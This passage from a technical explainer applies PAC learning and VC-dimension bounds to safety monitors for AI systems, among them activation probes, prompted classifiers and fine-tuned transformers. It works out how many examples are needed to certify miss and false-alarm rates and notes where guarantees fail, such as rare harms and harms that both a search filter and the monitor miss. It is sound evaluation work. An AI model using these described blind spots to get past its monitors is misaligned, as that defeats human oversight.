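Learning also leaves the realizable case when every transcript has one correct verdict but no member of H gives the correct verdict on all of them. Ben-David and colleagues ask whether fixed labels like these reduce the number of examples needed. The answer depends on the diameter of the class, K, which is the largest number of inputs on which two members disagree. For cut-off monitors on a continuous score, K is infinite, and the number of examples still grows as 1/ε². If K is finite, they prove that, for a fixed d and up to logarithmic factors, about K^(1/3)/ε examples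 are enough, and that some classes need that many. An earlier result had K in place of K^(1/3). Their learner memorizes the training labels and returns them when the same inputs come up again. On other inputs, it uses the member with the fewest training errors. The memorized labels are the exception list from the discussion of corrections, and here the list provably helps, because a finite diameter limits how many different inputs matter in comparing two members.

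### Removing the last logarithm

The table gives the rates up to constant factors. Picking a member with the fewest training errors falls short of the best possible rate only in the realizable case.

| Setting | Pick a member with the fewest training errors | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

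In the realizable case, a learner that picks any monitor that fits the data can need the extra factor of ln(1/ε). Suppose the class contains every monitor that flags at most d inputs, there are d/ε equally likely inputs, and the right monitor flags none of them. As long as at least d inputs remain unseen, a monitor that flags d of them fits the data perfectly but has an error of ε. Seeing all but d of the inputs takes about (d/ε) × ln(1/ε) random draws, because later draws mostly repeat earlier ones. In the running case there are 1,000 inputs, and an unlucky choice from the version space can still have an error of 1% after about 4,600 examples.

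In this class, a cautious rule avoids the problem by flagging only the inputs that were flagged in training. For some other classes, the logarithmic factor in the number of examples is unavoidable for any method that returns a member of H. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), whether a method allowed to return a classifier outside H could avoid this factor was a major open problem for decades.

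A majority vote among members of H is usually not itself in H. Hans Simon showed in 2015 why voting helps. Suppose a monitor g fits m examples that were not used to train another monitor, h. Some of those examples are inputs that h gets wrong, and g labels them correctly, so the two seldom make the same mistake. If h has error r, the chance that both are wrong on a new input is at most of the order of (d ln(rm/d) + ln(1/δ))/m. When r is a constant multiple of d/m, ln(rm/d) is a constant.

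Simon's learner still left a very slowly growing factor, which Hanneke removed with a recursive algorithm. The algorithm sets aside part of the data as a core and splits the rest into three parts. It then calls itself three times on the core, each time adding a different two of the three parts to the data that the resulting monitors must fit. Each call therefore produces a group of monitors trained without one of the parts, while the monitors from the other two calls fit that part. When the overall vote is wrong on some input, the majority is wrong in at least one of the three groups, and so are at least a quarter of the monitors in the other two groups. If we pick one group's vote and one monitor from another group at random, both are then wrong with probability at least 1/12. The error of the overall vote is therefore at most 12 times the average rate of shared mistakes, which is small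 by Simon's argument.

In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, Larsen (2022) writes that Hanneke's scheme has had little effect on practice, partly because the number of subsamples grows polynomially with the size of the data. Larsen proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 and most undergraduate courses teach, is also optimal. Bagging trains one classifier on each of several random subsamples and takes a vote, and Larsen showed that a logarithmic number of subsamples is enough. These learners repeatedly fit members of H to data, so the time each fit takes determines their running time. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) gives another optimal learner with a different trade-off in fitting time.

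The simplest scheme yet splits the data into three equal parts, trains one monitor on each and takes a majority vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that this reaches the best possible rate. When the vote is wrong, at least two of the three monitors are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most the sum, over the three pairs, of the rate at which both monitors are wrong. The proof shows that each of these three rates is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

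Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove an error bound of 10⁷ × (d + ln(1/δ))/n. In the running case, bringing this bound down to 1% would take 13 billion examples, while the older bound, which includes a logarithm, would need 29,000. The new result settles how the sample size grows, but it doesn't give developers a better number to plan with. The true constant may be far smaller than 10⁷, since Rawal and Zhivotovskiy aimed for a short proof.

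*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches the same rate with a different method, a randomized vote of five monitors. The paper considers n pairs of examples, where a coin toss decides which member of each pair is used for training. For the vote of five, it proves a bound of order d on how much information the learner's mistakes on all 2n examples give about the coin tosses. This is the first proof that any learner achieves this bound. The result extends to monitors with more than two verdicts if d is the DS dimension.

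### A bound with its constants

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies a VC bound to control systems whose equations are unknown. Such a system moves to a new state at each time step, subject to a random disturbance. Engineers specify a set of safe states and want evidence that the system stays inside it.

A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to every state. It must be at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside. From any safe state, and under any disturbance, its value at the next step must also be at least γ times its current value, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. These conditions prevent h from turning negative, so a system that starts in the safe set can't leave it.

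With unknown equations, nobody can check the last condition for every state and disturbance. Wu and colleagues instead look for a function that satisfies it on N observed transitions. Each candidate h defines a classifier that flags the transitions on which h breaks the condition, and d is the VC dimension of the class of these classifiers. If a search over the candidates finds one with no violations in the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its violations have a total probability of at most α, provided that

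N ≥ (5/α) × (ln(4/δ) + d × ln(40/α)).

For d = 10, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 4.4 + 82.9 = 87.3, and multiplying by 500 gives about 43,700 transitions. Nearly 95% of them are due to d. The formula is looser than the inequality from the ghost-sample proof, which gave 29,000 for the same values, but it is easier to use.

The finished certificate guarantees less than the definition of a barrier might suggest. An average violation rate of 1% allows some states to be much more dangerous than others, so Wu and colleagues write the rate α as a product α₁ × α₂. If both factors are 0.1, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of the safe states, measured by volume, have at least a 90% chance of leading to another safe state. This guarantee covers only one step. Wu and colleagues propose applying it again at each step, but the system may spend most of its time in the 10% of safe states that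 the guarantee leaves out. Even if the system never entered those states, ten steps at 90% each would guarantee only a 35% chance of staying safe throughout.

Wu and colleagues can also use fewer samples than the VC bound requires when h is linear in its m parameters. They use the scenario approach, a method from convex optimization in which at most m + 1 of the sampled transitions determine the solution. It requires N ≥ (2/α) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1). In one experiment with four parameters, α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this came to 15,053 transitions, compared with about 127,000 under the VC formula. The search found a valid certificate. A simulation of a million states with a thousand next steps each produced no exit from the safe set, so the system was much safer than the guarantee implied. The VC bound remains useful when h isn't linear in its parameters, such as when h is a neural network.

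### Checking a finished monitor

The bounds so far have to hold for every member of the class, because training might choose any of them. If the monitor is already fixed, the union bound has only one term. A monitor with true error above ε classifies n fresh examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below δ once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, that is about 3,000 examples. The VC dimension doesn't appear in this bound, so 3,000 examples are enough whether the monitor is a cut-off with one parameter or a network with a trillion.

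In the running case, if the monitor makes no mistakes on 300 fresh examples, we can be 95% confident that its error is at most 1%. Guaranteeing the same result before training took 29,000 examples. Developers who already have data can therefore train on most of it and hold some back for testing. But testing doesn't produce a good monitor, and if the monitor fails, the test doesn't show how much more training data would fix it. The learning bounds are needed for that.

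Test examples must meet the same sampling assumptions as training examples, and they must not be used to build the monitor, including to set its threshold. A few mistakes on the test are acceptable if the sample is larger. Showing an error rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 4,700 examples if the monitor makes one mistake and about 6,300 if it makes two.

If developers test k monitors on the same examples and keep one with a perfect score, the union bound has k terms, and the required number of examples becomes (ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε. At ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, choosing among 20 monitors requires about 6,000 examples, and choosing among 100 requires about 7,600.

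Here k must count every monitor the developers might have tested, which can be far more than they did test. Suppose they test a monitor, adjust it based on the result and test again, for up to ten rounds. If they see only pass or fail and stop at the first pass, each round has only one possible monitor, because all the earlier ones must have failed, so k = 10. If they instead see a score with 100 possible values, the second monitor could be any of 100, the third any of 10,000, and the tenth any of about 10¹⁸. They then need a perfect score on about 44,500 examples to support the same claim. Developers can avoid most of this increase by limiting what they see from each round or by drawing a new test set.

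### When harm is rare

Suppose one input in a million is harmful. A monitor that never flags anything misses every harmful input, but its error rate is only one in a million. It has a 99.7% chance of making no errors on a test of 3,000 random examples, and a tester who then concluded that its error rate is below 0.1% would be right.

For rare harms, developers need to know the miss rate, the fraction of harmful inputs that the monitor passes. Only harmful examples can be used to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the monitor must catch all of about 300 harmful examples. If one input in a million is harmful, finding that many in random traffic means labelling about 300 million inputs. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmful examples, which means labelling about three billion inputs.

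Labelling errors make random traffic even less useful. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless input in a thousand as harmful, a million inputs yield about 1,000 false "harmful" labels and one correct one. Reviewers would need to recheck those labels before using them to measure the miss rate.

Developers can find harmful examples with fewer labels by searching where such examples are more common. If one in a thousand of the inputs a filter selects is harmful, finding 300 harmful examples takes about 300,000 labels. The resulting miss rate applies only to harmful inputs that the filter selects, so it leaves out any harm that both the filter and the monitor miss. Writing harmful examples by hand has a similar drawback, since the guarantee then covers only inputs like those the writers thought of.

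Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate test on harmless examples, which are plentiful. If one input in a million is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful input. Reducing that to one false alarm per harmful input requires a rate of about one in a million. Showing that a monitor achieves this rate takes about three million harmless examples with none flagged.

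If one input in a million is harmful, a random training sample of 43,700 inputs has a 96% chance of containing no harmful ones. In that case, a monitor that never flags anything fits every example, so it is in the version space if H contains it. Developers can instead collect harmful and harmless examples separately and apply the VC bound to each group. If d = 10 and H contains a perfect monitor, a monitor that classifies 43,700 harmful training examples correctly is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to have a miss rate of at most 1%. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most one in a million with the same confidence, the bound requires about 900 million harmless examples, 300 times as many as are needed to check a finished monitor.

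## How large is the VC dimension of the monitors in use?

The running case used d = 10 for convenience. For monitors that developers use on AI systems, upper bounds on d range from 3 to more than 100 billion, depending mainly on how much of the monitor's design can change during training. When d is large, the ghost-sample inequality requires about 2,776 examples per unit of d at ε = 1% and δ = 5%, if some member of the class makes no mistakes.

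### Linear probes

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of a model's internal activations with a cut-off, so its VC dimension is one more than the number of activations it reads. A probe on 4,096 activations has d = 4,097, provided there are 4,097 texts whose activations do not all lie in one hyperplane (the many-dimensional counterpart of a plane). About 11.4 million examples are enough for any such probe that fits them all. The lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) means that 12,800 examples are not enough for any learner on the least favourable distribution of inputs.

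*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and the AI company Anthropic, reports on probes trained on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels. The simplest probe reads one layer of the model at the last token (a word or part of one). On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5, this probe has 3,584 weights, so its VC dimension d is 3,585. The largest training set had 279 labels per unit of d, and the smallest had fewer than one label per hundred units of d. The bound requires about 10 million examples, ten times the largest set.

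The shortfall is greater than that, because the examples come in pairs. In one dataset, each pair is a true statement and the same statement with a wrong answer. The two halves of a pair are not independent, so a million labels amount to at most 500,000 independent draws.

Wu and Wei also tested a larger probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic developed this probe to stop users from extracting help with weapons. It reads every layer at every token, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many as the simple probe. It smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens and uses the highest smoothed score as the score of the whole exchange.

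Taking the highest score can raise the VC dimension above the number of weights plus one, because the probe flags an exchange if any part of it passes the cut-off. In n exchanges of T tokens each, there are at most nT smoothed sets of activations. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a linear monitor with D = 100,353 can label these in at most (enT/D)ᴰ ways. Those labels determine the verdicts on the exchanges, so the probe can shatter the n exchanges only if 2ⁿ is at most (enT/D)ᴰ. For T = 1,000, 2ⁿ exceeds that bound once n is above about 1.54 million. If the activations can take any values, the VC dimension is therefore between 100,353 and about 1.54 million, so a million labelled exchanges may be fewer than the VC dimension.

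Other ways of combining tokens avoid this increase. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six methods in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. One averages the token scores. Because each score is a weighted sum of activations, this gives the same result as applying a linear monitor to the average activations, so d is again the number of weights plus one. This probe did nearly as well as the best of the six, which learns a second set of weights for how much each token counts.

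In the experiments, probes learned from far fewer labels than the bounds require. Wu and Wei measured error as the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example it should pass than to a random example it should flag, so guessing gives 0.5. With more labels, the error falls from 0.5 towards a floor that depends on the model. For the all-layer probe on the true-or-false task with the 7-billion-parameter model, their fitted formula has the error falling halfway to its floor at roughly 1,200 labels, or one label for every 80 weights. With so few labels, a linear monitor can fit any labelling of examples in general position, so the VC bound gives no guarantee.

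The comparison between the two designs follows the theory. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the small probe was better below about 9,100 labels and the large one was better above that. But comparing models shows the opposite trend. The all-layer probe needed 8,200 labels to reach the halfway point on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and only 240 on the largest, although the largest has many more activations to read. The VC dimension depends on what the weights could express, not on how clearly the model's activations already separate true statements from false ones.

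Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Fewer attacks got past the probe as it read more layers, even though each layer adds thousands of weights. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe.

### Monitors steered by a prompt

Developers can also build a monitor without training any weights. They give a language model an instruction followed by the input to judge, and read the verdict from its reply. If only the instruction can change, and the model always gives the same reply to the same text, the class has at most one monitor per instruction.

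Suppose the prompt can have up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ such prompts, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is just under 1,661, so d is at most 1,660. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the finite-class bound, which uses the number of monitors directly, requires about 115,000 examples. The VC bound would require 4.6 million, because its ghost-sample argument is loose when we can count the class.

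The true VC dimension may be much lower than 1,660, since many prompts are gibberish or produce the same verdicts as other prompts. It is probably not tiny, though, because a prompt could instruct the model to flag only the words on a list. If the instruction takes ten tokens and the model follows it, the other 90 tokens can list any subset of 90 one-token inputs, so the class shatters all 90.

Each extra token raises the cap on d by 16.6. If all 10,000 tokens of a written policy can change, the cap is 166,096, and the finite-class bound requires 11.5 million examples.

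Development teams usually compare only a few prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe monitors at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers used one fixed prompt for their prompted monitors, tried eight others and found no significant improvement. The nine prompts form a class of nine monitors, so d is at most 3, and 520 examples are enough if one of the prompts makes no mistakes.

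McKenzie and colleagues chose among four prompt templates for each model. Each template gives a monitor that returns a probability, and a cut-off turns that probability into a verdict, so the class consists of four families of cut-off monitors. Each family can label n inputs in at most n + 1 ways, and all four include the labellings "flag all" and "flag none". Together they produce at most 4(n − 1) + 2 labellings. For four inputs that is 14, fewer than the 16 needed to shatter them, so d is at most 3 here as well.

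These small numbers apply only if the developers wrote the prompts before looking at the examples. If they rewrote a prompt each time it led to a mistake, the limit of 1,660 is more accurate.

A small class may also contain no good monitor. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the fixed prompt missed 8.6% of short attack requests and flagged 14% of harmless questions that resembled attacks. Because no perfect prompt is available, the agnostic bound applies, and estimating the error of all nine prompts to within one percentage point takes about 29,400 examples.

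### Counting the labellings of a neural network

Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested pass the activations through a small neural network before classifying them. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. We can't read the VC dimension of these probes from the geometry of a single boundary, so we count labellings instead.

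The method holds the inputs fixed and treats the weights as the variables. For example, a network with two ReLU units and a single input, x = 1, has the output w₃ × ReLU(w₁) + w₄ × ReLU(w₂). If both units are on, the output is w₃w₁ + w₄w₂. If only one is on, it is w₃w₁ or w₄w₂, and if both are off, it is 0. In each case the output is a polynomial in the weights, and the monitor classifies the input by the sign of that polynomial.

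Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that a collection of polynomials can have only a limited number of sign patterns. In the form used by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, m polynomials of degree at most r in W variables, with m at least W, have at most

2 × (2emr/W)ᵂ

patterns of positive and non-positive signs. For example, 20 linear functions of two variables correspond to 20 lines in the plane. The lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions, each with its own pattern of signs. Warren's bound gives 5,911, which is too high but still far below the 1,048,576 patterns that 20 independent signs would allow.

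Bartlett and colleagues apply this layer by layer to a network with W weights and L layers. For n fixed inputs, the sum into each first-layer unit is linear in the weights. The signs of these sums divide the space of weights into regions, and within a region each first-layer unit stays on or stays off for a given input. The second layer multiplies the first layer's outputs by new weights, so within a region its sums are polynomials of degree 2. Their signs divide each region further. The degree rises by one with each layer, and after the last layer the verdict on each input is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most L.

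The product of Warren's bounds for all the layers limits the number of labellings. Each layer contributes an exponent of up to W, because the weights from earlier layers still appear in the polynomials of later ones, and the exponents add up to at most LW. A network that shatters n inputs produces 2ⁿ labellings, and comparing 2ⁿ with the limit shows that d is at most of the order of WL log W.

If each unit outputs only 0 or 1, depth does not affect this bound. Once we know which units are on, their outputs are constants, so the earlier weights drop out of the polynomials. The exponents then add up to W, and d is at most on the order of W log W.

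Bartlett and colleagues also construct ReLU networks whose VC dimension is at least of the order of WL log(W/L). Their networks store labels in the binary digits of the weights. Each input specifies an index j and a digit position i. The first layer selects the jth stored number, and the remaining layers extract its digits and output the ith one. Since the stored digits can be anything, the network can label these inputs in every possible way. Deeper networks can extract more digits, so a single weight can account for many labels. As with the sine waves, the construction needs very precise weights.

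For practical depths, the upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of ReLU networks agree up to a constant factor. A probe that feeds 4,096 activations into 100 ReLU units and combines their outputs in a weighted sum has 409,801 weights. By a version of the upper bound with explicit constants, its VC dimension is at most 10.9 million, or about 27 per weight.

### Transformers

Current language models are transformers. They alternate feed-forward layers, like those of the networks above, with attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. A monitor fine-tuned from a language model is therefore a transformer too, and its VC dimension can also depend on the length of its input text.

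In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) extend the counting method to hard attention, in which each position collects information only from the highest-scoring position, or positions if several tie. For L layers, W weights and a text of T tokens, they prove that d is at most of order LW log(TW). They also construct transformers for which d is at least of order LW log(TW/L), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible.

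The length T matters so little because hard attention makes a limited number of discrete choices. Once we know which of any two positions scores higher, and which ReLU units are on, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. For n texts, each attention layer adds at most about nWT³ comparisons, because it has at most W attention heads (parts of the layer that attend separately), T positions that collect information, and about T²/2 pairs of positions to compare. Warren's bound has the number of polynomials in its base and W in its exponent, so the factor T³ adds only a multiple of log T to the logarithm. For a transformer with 8 billion weights, lengthening the text from a thousand tokens to a million raises the upper bound by 23%.

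The proof of the lower bound uses the text as a lookup table. A text of 1,025 tokens is long enough to list all 1,024 ways of labelling ten inputs. The weights determine which entry an attention layer looks up, and one lookup gives the labels of all ten inputs. Repeating this in every layer, for a number of groups of inputs proportional to W, gives the factor LW log T.

Some monitors write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. If the training data include every token of the correct reasoning, the learner can look for a transformer that reproduces all of it. Yang and colleagues show that the number of examples needed then grows like LW log((T + T′)W), where T′ is the number of tokens written. Longer reasoning adds little to this number because T′ appears only inside the logarithm.

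These results assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, a fixed positional encoding (the numbers that represent each token's position), and no layer normalization, a rescaling of activations that most language models use. They differ most from practice in assuming hard attention. Language models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, proportional to the exponential of its score. Exponentials are not polynomials, so Warren's bound does not apply to them directly.

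In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed architecture with softmax attention, d is at most of the order of n⁴, where n is now the input length. The bound allows layer normalization and any positional encoding, but it still assumes exact real arithmetic, and its constant factor depends on the architecture.

Their proof replaces Warren's bound with two results from the 1990s. Karpinski and Macintyre showed that the VC dimension is limited by the logarithm of the number of separate pieces in the solution sets of certain equations in the weights. Khovanskii's theorem bounds that logarithm, for equations that contain exponentials, by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention computes one exponential for each pair of positions in each layer and head, so the number of exponentials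 is on the order of n², and its square is on the order of n⁴.

Dooley and colleagues also prove that d can grow at least in proportion to n. They construct a transformer that can compute any rule on strings of n zeros and ones that depends only on the number of ones. There are n + 1 possible counts, so if we take one string for each count, the class can label these n + 1 strings in every possible way. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound is about a thousand and the upper bound is about a trillion, ignoring constants.

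Softmax may not be the cause of the growth in proportion to n. The construction uses a different positional encoding for each rule, whereas Yang and colleagues prove that d grows only with log T when the encoding is fixed.

A low VC dimension can also show that a monitor is too simple for its task. Suppose the first of n entries in a text names another entry, and the monitor must flag the text if the named entry is 1. A monitor that checks whether a command uses a variable with a forbidden value faces a similar problem. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) treats the first entry as the input and the others as weights. The other entries can be set to give the n − 1 possible first entries any combination of verdicts, so a correct monitor must shatter all n − 1.

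In a transformer with one softmax layer, the exponentials for the first entry and for the rest of the text can be summed separately. Combining the two sums takes only additions and a division, and a small ReLU network then computes the output. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum showed that a class of functions has a small VC dimension if the functions have few parameters and take few arithmetic steps to compute. Kozachinskiy concludes that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if the number of activations per token, or the size of the network after the attention layer, grows as a power of n.

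### What finite precision changes

The formulas for networks and transformers treat weights as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits. As with the 32-bit sine monitors, d is therefore at most the total number of bits that training can set. This limit holds for any depth, kind of attention or input length, as long as the monitor always classifies a given input the same way.

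A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has a VC dimension of at most 1.28 × 10¹¹. If it has 32 layers and reads 100,000 tokens, the formula LW log₂(TW) for hard attention, with its unknown constant set to 1, gives about 1.3 × 10¹³, a hundred times that limit. For softmax attention, n⁴ alone is 10²⁰.

Even for a small network, the number of bits used to store the weights can set a lower cap on the VC dimension than the formula for real-valued weights. For the probe with 100 ReLU units, that formula gives a bound of 10.9 million. At 16 bits each, the probe's weights take up 6.6 million bits, so the cap is lower. At 32 bits each, the cap would be 13.1 million, and the formula would give the better bound. A linear probe's 16-bit weights take up 65,552 bits, so the cap does not improve on d = 4,097.

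Counting bits can still reduce the number of examples required. Each stored bit doubles the size of the class, so at ε = 1% a 16-bit weight adds about 1,100 examples to the finite-class bound, while each unit of d adds 2,776 to the VC bound. A linear probe on 4,096 activations with 16-bit weights therefore needs 4.5 million examples instead of 11.4 million. The training error must be measured on the stored monitor, because rounding the weights after training can change its verdicts.

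Only the bits that training can change count towards the cap on VC dimension. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of some of their language-model monitors, including one with 8 billion parameters. Developers can instead freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If the adapter has 10 million 16-bit weights, the cap is 160 million, whatever the size of the frozen model.

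The table gives the number of examples required at ε = 1% and δ = 5% for 16-bit weights, assuming that some member of the class makes no mistakes. Large networks often learn from far fewer examples.

| Design | VC dimension | Examples, from the VC dimension | Examples, from counting the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among nine fixed prompts | at most 3 | 9,500 | 520 |
| Any prompt of up to 100 tokens | at most 1,660 | 4.6 million | 115,000 |
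| Linear probe on 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 11.4 million | 4.5 million |
| All-layer probe with 100,352 weights, on exchanges of 1,000 tokens | 100,353 to 1.54 million | up to 4.3 billion | 111 million |
| Probe with 100 ReLU units on 4,096 activations | at most 6.6 million | 18 billion | 454 million |
| Adapter with 10 million weights | at most 160 million | 444 billion | 11 billion |
| Fully fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights | at most 128 billion | 355 trillion | 8.9 trillion |

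## Do the bounds say anything about large neural monitors?

For a monitor fine-tuned from a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the bounds give no information at any realistic sample size. Training can set 128 billion bits, so ln|H| is about 8.9 × 10¹⁰. The largest dataset used to train safety monitors in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) has 300,567 labelled examples. If the monitor gets all of them right, the finite-class formula limits its true error to about 29.5 million percent. This bound is vacuous, because every monitor satisfies it. It first drops below 100% at about 89 billion examples.

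The VC bound is no more informative. When 2n is at most d, the Sauer-Shelah lemma allows all 2²ⁿ labellings of the training and ghost samples, so the bound on the chance of a bad monitor is above 1 for every ε. If d is near its cap of 128 billion, this holds for up to about 64 billion training examples.

A better proof could not fix this for the whole class. If H shatters the training inputs together with the inputs the monitor will receive later, then some monitor in H fits the training data but is wrong on every later input that was not in the training data. Any guarantee for all the monitors that fit the data has to cover that one, even if training would never find it.

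### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors showed that ordinary image networks have this much flexibility. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, with one picked at random. They trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the true ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both cases. On new images, it scored about 86% when trained on the true labels and about 10% when trained on the random ones, which is no better than guessing.

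The two runs shared an architecture, a training procedure and a perfect training score. A bound based only on those three things must give the same value for both, and that value can't be below the second run's 90% error. The usual methods for restraining a network explained little of the difference between the runs. Switching off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images in training with the true labels lowered test accuracy only from about 89% to 86%.

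Rademacher complexity turns this experiment into a bound. For yes/no monitors, we keep the n training inputs, label them with fair coin tosses and find the member of H that agrees with the most tosses. If the best agreement averages 55% over many rounds of tosses, the Rademacher complexity R is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every monitor in H then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R + 3 × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

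For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.04, so the true error is at most 14 percentage points above the training error.

Unlike d, R depends on the actual inputs. It is at most √(2 ln Π(n)/n), which is 0.12 for cut-off monitors on 1,000 inputs. But if a class can fit every random labelling of the sample, R = 1 and the bound is vacuous again. Large networks can usually fit every labelling, as can linear probes with more weights than training examples.

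### A failure of uniform convergence

One possible fix is to count only the classifiers that training is likely to produce. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that even this can fail for a linear classifier that makes almost no mistakes.

In their example, each input consists of a weak signal, which reveals the correct label, and a very long list of random numbers, the noise. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weights to the sum of the "flag" inputs minus the sum of the "pass" inputs. On a fresh input, the signal moves the score by 4 in the right direction. The noise adds almost nothing, because in so many dimensions fresh noise is nearly at right angles to the noise in the training set. But on a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise, which moves the score about 32 further in the right direction.

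Suppose we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the signals and labels the same. The noise is symmetric, so this reversed set was just as likely to be drawn as the original. On each of its examples, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes about −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong, although its true error is close to zero.

Uniform convergence would require that, on most samples, all the likely classifiers have training errors close to their true errors. Every sample is the reverse of an equally likely one, so on nearly every sample, some likely classifier has a training error almost 100 percentage points away from its true error. Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two nested spheres a point lies on. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched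 its label, the network misclassified nearly all the moved points.

The VC bound still holds, even for the worst distribution and for any way of choosing among the monitors that fit the training data. A tighter guarantee has to use some property of the data or of the classifier that training produced.

Deleting the noise weights in the linear example gives a simpler classifier that is the same for every training set and agrees with the trained one on almost every fresh input. The trained classifier can be wrong only where the simpler one is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the simpler one's error plus the rate of disagreement. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) applies this idea to deep networks. It bounds a large model's error using a surrogate, a second model with a tight error guarantee, and estimates how often the two disagree from unlabelled data. For example, if the surrogate's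 error is at most 17% and the two disagree on at most 3% of inputs, the large model's error is at most 20%. Developers don't have to change the large model, but they need to find a surrogate that has a tight guarantee and rarely disagrees with it.

### Margins

The margin of a linear monitor is the distance from its boundary to the nearest input. From here on, let R be a radius around the origin that contains all inputs, and suppose some boundary through the origin separates the inputs to flag from the inputs to pass with margin γ. The perceptron, a training method from the 1950s, starts with all weights at zero and processes the examples one by one. After each mistake, it adds the input to the weights if the right answer was "flag" and subtracts it if the right answer was "pass".

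Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the good boundary. It also raises the squared length of the weight vector by at most R², because the perceptron corrects itself only when its score has the wrong sign or is zero. After M mistakes, the weights have moved at least γM in that direction, but their length is at most R√M. Therefore γM ≤ R√M, so M is at most (R/γ)².

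The number of activations doesn't appear in this limit. If R/γ = 10, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the stream of examples. It predicts each example before learning from it, so its expected true error, averaged over n stages, is at most 100/n. With 10,000 examples that is 1%, whether the probe reads 4,096 activations or 100,000. The VC bound required 11.4 million examples for the smaller probe, though it holds with 95% confidence, while the perceptron bound holds only on average.

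The same argument limits how many inputs linear monitors can shatter. If they could label some M inputs in every possible way with margin γ, an opponent could mark each of the perceptron's predictions wrong and force M mistakes. So M is at most (R/γ)², and this bound replaces the VC dimension when there is a margin.

Margins are harder to use for deep networks. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every score without changing any verdict, so a bound must divide the margin by some measure of the size of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter found that, for networks trained on images of handwritten digits, these measures grew so fast with the size of the training set that several published bounds got worse with more data, while the networks' actual error fell.

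### Gradient descent on a half-space

Even where a VC bound is informative, training may not achieve the rate it gives. *Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors*, a forum post, starts from the best possible rates, which are an error proportional to d/n when the labels are clean and an excess error proportional to √(d/n) when they are noisy. At the clean-label rate, 100 times as many examples would cut the error by a factor of 100. In the post's trial of gradient descent, the error fell more slowly, roughly as 1/√n, so the same increase would cut it only by a factor of 10.

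The post connects this with a known result for gradient descent on convex loss functions. Over n steps, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most an amount proportional to √n, so the average excess is at most proportional to 1/√n. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them this is only a guess at how training behaves.

The trial doesn't contradict the theory either. For half-spaces, the d/n rate (up to a logarithm) applies to any method that returns a boundary consistent with all the examples, but gradient descent may stop before finding one. If inputs lie right up to the true boundary, any small error in the learned boundary's angle misclassifies some of them. A margin leaves a gap around the true boundary, so a slightly tilted one can still classify every input correctly. According to the post, far fewer examples should be enough in that case, and the number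 should depend on the margin, not the dimension.

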